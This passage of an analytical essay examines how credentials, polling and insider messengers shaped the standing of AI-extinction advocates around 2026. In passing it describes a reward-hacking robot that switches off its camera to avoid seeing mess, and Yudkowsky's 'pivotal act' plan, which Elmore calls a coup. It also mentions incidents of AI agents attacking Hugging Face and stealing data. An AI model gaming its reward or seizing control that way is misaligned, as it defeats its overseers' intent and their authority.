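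Polls show widespread fear of AI. In October 2025, before the incidents of 2026, 53% of the 1,770 American adults YouGov surveyed thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In mid-September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 45% and 51% favoured a pause, as Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports. The two polls used different questions, so they don't measure how much opinion changed between them.

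Public First's interviews took place a week after Coxon resigned, but support for a pause didn't depend on him. The day after his resignation, Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely American voters, most or all of whom must have answered before the news broke. They considered a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new regulator existed. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 63% of Republicans supported it, along with larger shares of Democrats and independents. Support for a bill is usually higher when the survey question presents the case for it than it would be after a campaign against it, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

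These figures make it hard to argue that credential disputes led the public to dismiss the danger. Most people have probably never heard of Yudkowsky, let alone details of his education.

### Whom governments consult

Officials have mostly turned to eminent scientists and company executives. The witnesses at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on AI regulation in July 2023 were Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, who has a doctorate in physics and runs Anthropic. Later that year, the British government chose Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety. He has a doctorate in computer science but had collaborated with MIRI.

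Governments didn't entirely exclude the less conventional part of the field. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, took part in a closed Senate forum on catastrophic scenarios in December 2023. These are prominent examples, not a full count of witnesses and advisers, and they don't show why officials chose them. A committee might have avoided Yudkowsky because he has no degree, because he had written about airstrikes, or because Bengio was available. In any case, people whose qualifications lawmakers had no reason to question told them that AI might cause a catastrophe.

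By September 2026, building AI had become an important qualification in itself. In her annual address, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that if the people developing the technology were clear, politicians should be too. Dima (2026) reports in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* that she then invited the leading laboratories to talks on the pace of development. Bender, who had complained that journalists trusted people in the industry too readily, could make the same complaint about this invitation.

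Two campaigners have described a change in congressional offices after Coxon resigned. Holly Elmore, founder of the protest group PauseAI US, brought volunteers to meet their representatives about four days after Coxon's announcement. In an October 2026 conversation with Shapira, she recalled that the offices "wanted a lot of details suddenly". Shapira, who volunteers for the group, had joined a call with congressional staff a few weeks earlier. The staff ruled out a treaty and joked about "face huggers", having only half understood the attack on Hugging Face. After Coxon resigned, he said, staff wanted to know how much money the US AI Safety Institute should get.

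Elmore and Shapira both want to believe that their campaign is working, and a handful of meetings is weak evidence about Congress. But they say the volunteers got meetings because they were voters, and that the staff didn't ask about anyone's degree. Sanders and Casar announced their proposal the week before Coxon resigned, so at least two members of Congress didn't need his warning.

### Papers and spokespeople for sceptical audiences

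The field had begun to address machine learning researchers in their own terms a decade earlier. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared online in June 2016. Four of its six authors, Amodei, Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, were also the advisers who assessed MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy that year. The paper described how ordinary learning systems might cause accidents, with a cleaning robot as its running example. If engineers reward the robot for speed, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera. It may also try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or behave badly in a building unlike the ones where it trained. Its owners also can't check every object it throws away, which is the problem of scalable oversight.

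The robot that switches off its camera has much the same fault as Bostrom's smile-seeking machine, but a graduate student could study the robot's version in a simulation within a few months. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argued that people didn't need to imagine superintelligence to take such accidents seriously, so a sceptic could work on them without endorsing Yudkowsky.

Amodei and his co-authors released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" without peer review, as MIRI had done with much of its work. It became one of the best-known papers on AI safety, which suggests that the lack of peer review wasn't the main weakness of MIRI's papers. Amodei's group had better credentials in machine learning than MIRI's researchers, but they also chose different problems and wrote in a different style, so the paper's success doesn't show which difference mattered most.

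Field's survey is also a reason not to exaggerate that success. The paper helped to popularise the term "scalable oversight", but only 23% of his 111 respondents knew it well or fairly well, compared with 21% for "instrumental convergence", a difference of two or three people. Publishing for the right audience seems to have made the term hardly more familiar than one from a philosophy journal, though researchers may work on the problem without using the name.

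Money helped to recruit people with stronger credentials. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on grants and nonprofits that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This spending produced a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some campaigners have since turned to social video, where expertise matters less than having an audience. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with a popular creator drew 1.6 million.

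Other groups have chosen company insiders as speakers. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of the companies, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, and that Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they aren't representative. The article also quotes Kokotajlo, introducing him as a former OpenAI researcher. Journalists now mention his two years at the company before his unfinished philosophy doctorate, although his forecasts rest on the same reasoning as before.

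Reporters still quote Soares too. When Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* covered Coxon's resignation, its reporters interviewed Soares and specialists who disagreed with him. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, explained that a virus design is far from a working virus, because making one depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of assembly right. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that nobody could test the doomsday claims. Neither objection, as Scripps News reports it, depends on Soares's lack of a doctorate. Xing's knowledge of biology made his criticism more informative, which is a much better use of credentials than dismissing people who lack them.

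### Yudkowsky as the public face

Advocates disagree about whether Yudkowsky has become a liability. Elmore thinks he has, and in her conversation with Shapira she accused him of doing things "specifically to alienate and damage the reputation of the cause". Her breaking point was a photograph of him that paid homage to an earlier picture with Aella, a writer known for her work on sex. Elmore felt the photograph made her public work on AI safety harder.

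Yudkowsky once hoped that MIRI would build a safe AI and use it for a "pivotal act", his term for a decisive step that would prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. Elmore's more serious complaint is that this would have been a coup, because a few people would have decided the world's future without asking anyone else. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky meant the AI to pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and that this already respects their consent. Elmore replied that Yudkowsky has never considered whether he was entitled to try.

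Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard, which Shapira mentioned when he introduced her, but she didn't hold Yudkowsky's education against him. She criticized him for planning a pivotal act and posing for a photograph, and a professor who had done either would face the same criticism. Shapira thinks campaigners ask too much of Yudkowsky, who laid the foundations of their movement, and fears they will end up attacking one another.

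It is hard to judge how much harm Yudkowsky has done. Elmore can describe her own experience, but in the same conversation she said she could hardly believe how far events had vindicated her group. If his behaviour was putting politicians off, other things outweighed it that autumn. It might still have deterred potential allies she never met.

A dispute in the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal concerned Yudkowsky's expertise. One commenter argued that Yudkowsky had no training or research experience in deep learning, and that some experts thought he misunderstood its basics. The commenter considered this important because MIRI had asked for $6 million to $10 million that donors could instead give to poor people or other safety organisations. He also thought that MIRI's leaders handled criticism badly, and that this would be a bigger handicap now that the institute did advocacy rather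 than research.

A defender replied that anyone can find a credentialed person who will say almost anything, so people who want to defer to experts should look at the balance of expert opinion. He added that many respected researchers, including Hinton, take Yudkowsky's warning seriously. The critic answered that Hinton had endorsed the worry about extinction, not Yudkowsky's grasp of deep learning. The critic was right about this, because someone can reach a sound conclusion while misunderstanding part of the subject. Whether Yudkowsky's understanding should matter to a donor depends on what the money is for. A campaign to publicise a danger that Hinton also sees doesn't need Yudkowsky to understand every detail of neural networks, but it does need him to avoid technical mistakes that opponents could use to discredit it.

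Another participant said that something other than expert opinion had persuaded him. He thought an attentive reader could have seen the danger between 2005 and 2015, when most experts considered superintelligence too distant to worry about. If he is right, the early advocates' lack of standing delayed other people's response. That delay would be a real harm, but the audience's deference to experts would have caused it, and the advocates could have reduced it only by getting credentials or finding people who had them.

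### Other reasons the field's standing changed

While critics and advocates argued over credentials, AI systems improved enormously, and researchers' forecasts moved closer to the advocates' as a result. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, other companies disclosed similar incidents. An Insider.gr article summarises Bloomberg's assessment that the people who predict disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, and that the incidents may have made the public aware of their fears. If so, the field's standing fell and rose again while Yudkowsky's education stayed the same.

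In the same month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". When Information Age published *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data*, the letter had over 1,250 signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other firms. The signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The article presents the letter as a plea to slow AI down, but the passages it quotes warn only that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to do so. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could have signed it. The letter nevertheless made it much harder to claim that people who build AI see no reason for restraint.

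Well-known specialists went further after Coxon resigned. Christiano wrote that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

Better messengers may not be the only reason the warning became credible. The letter, the incidents and the resignations came within about ten weeks of one another, and the incidents gave the new messengers something to talk about. Shapira's account of the joking staff suggests that news of the hack wasn't enough in one office, and that Coxon's resignation made the difference. Elmore compares the resignation to the last bit of heat that makes water boil, which would mean that everything before it contributed too.

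The effects of credential challenges are also hard to separate from those of attention. Critics rarely challenge someone nobody is listening to, so challenges are most common when an advocate is doing well. Anyone who simply compared challenges with influence over time might conclude that being called unqualified makes a person more influential. Critics also seldom challenge credentials alone, so a reader who loses faith in Yudkowsky after a hostile profile may be reacting to his missing degree, his failed forecasts, his fan fiction or his certainty that everyone will die.

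An experiment could separate some of these by giving randomly chosen readers one identical text and attributing it to a self-taught writer, a professor or a former company researcher. It would have to be large. Suppose half of the readers who see the professor's name find the text convincing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about

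2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

readers for each name. Field included a small reading test in his survey, in which he randomly assigned experts one of four texts, among them a passage by Russell and an ordinary news article. He found no significant effect on their beliefs, though readers rated Russell's passage the most convincing. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, and by the same formula groups of that size could reliably reveal only a gap of around 40 points.
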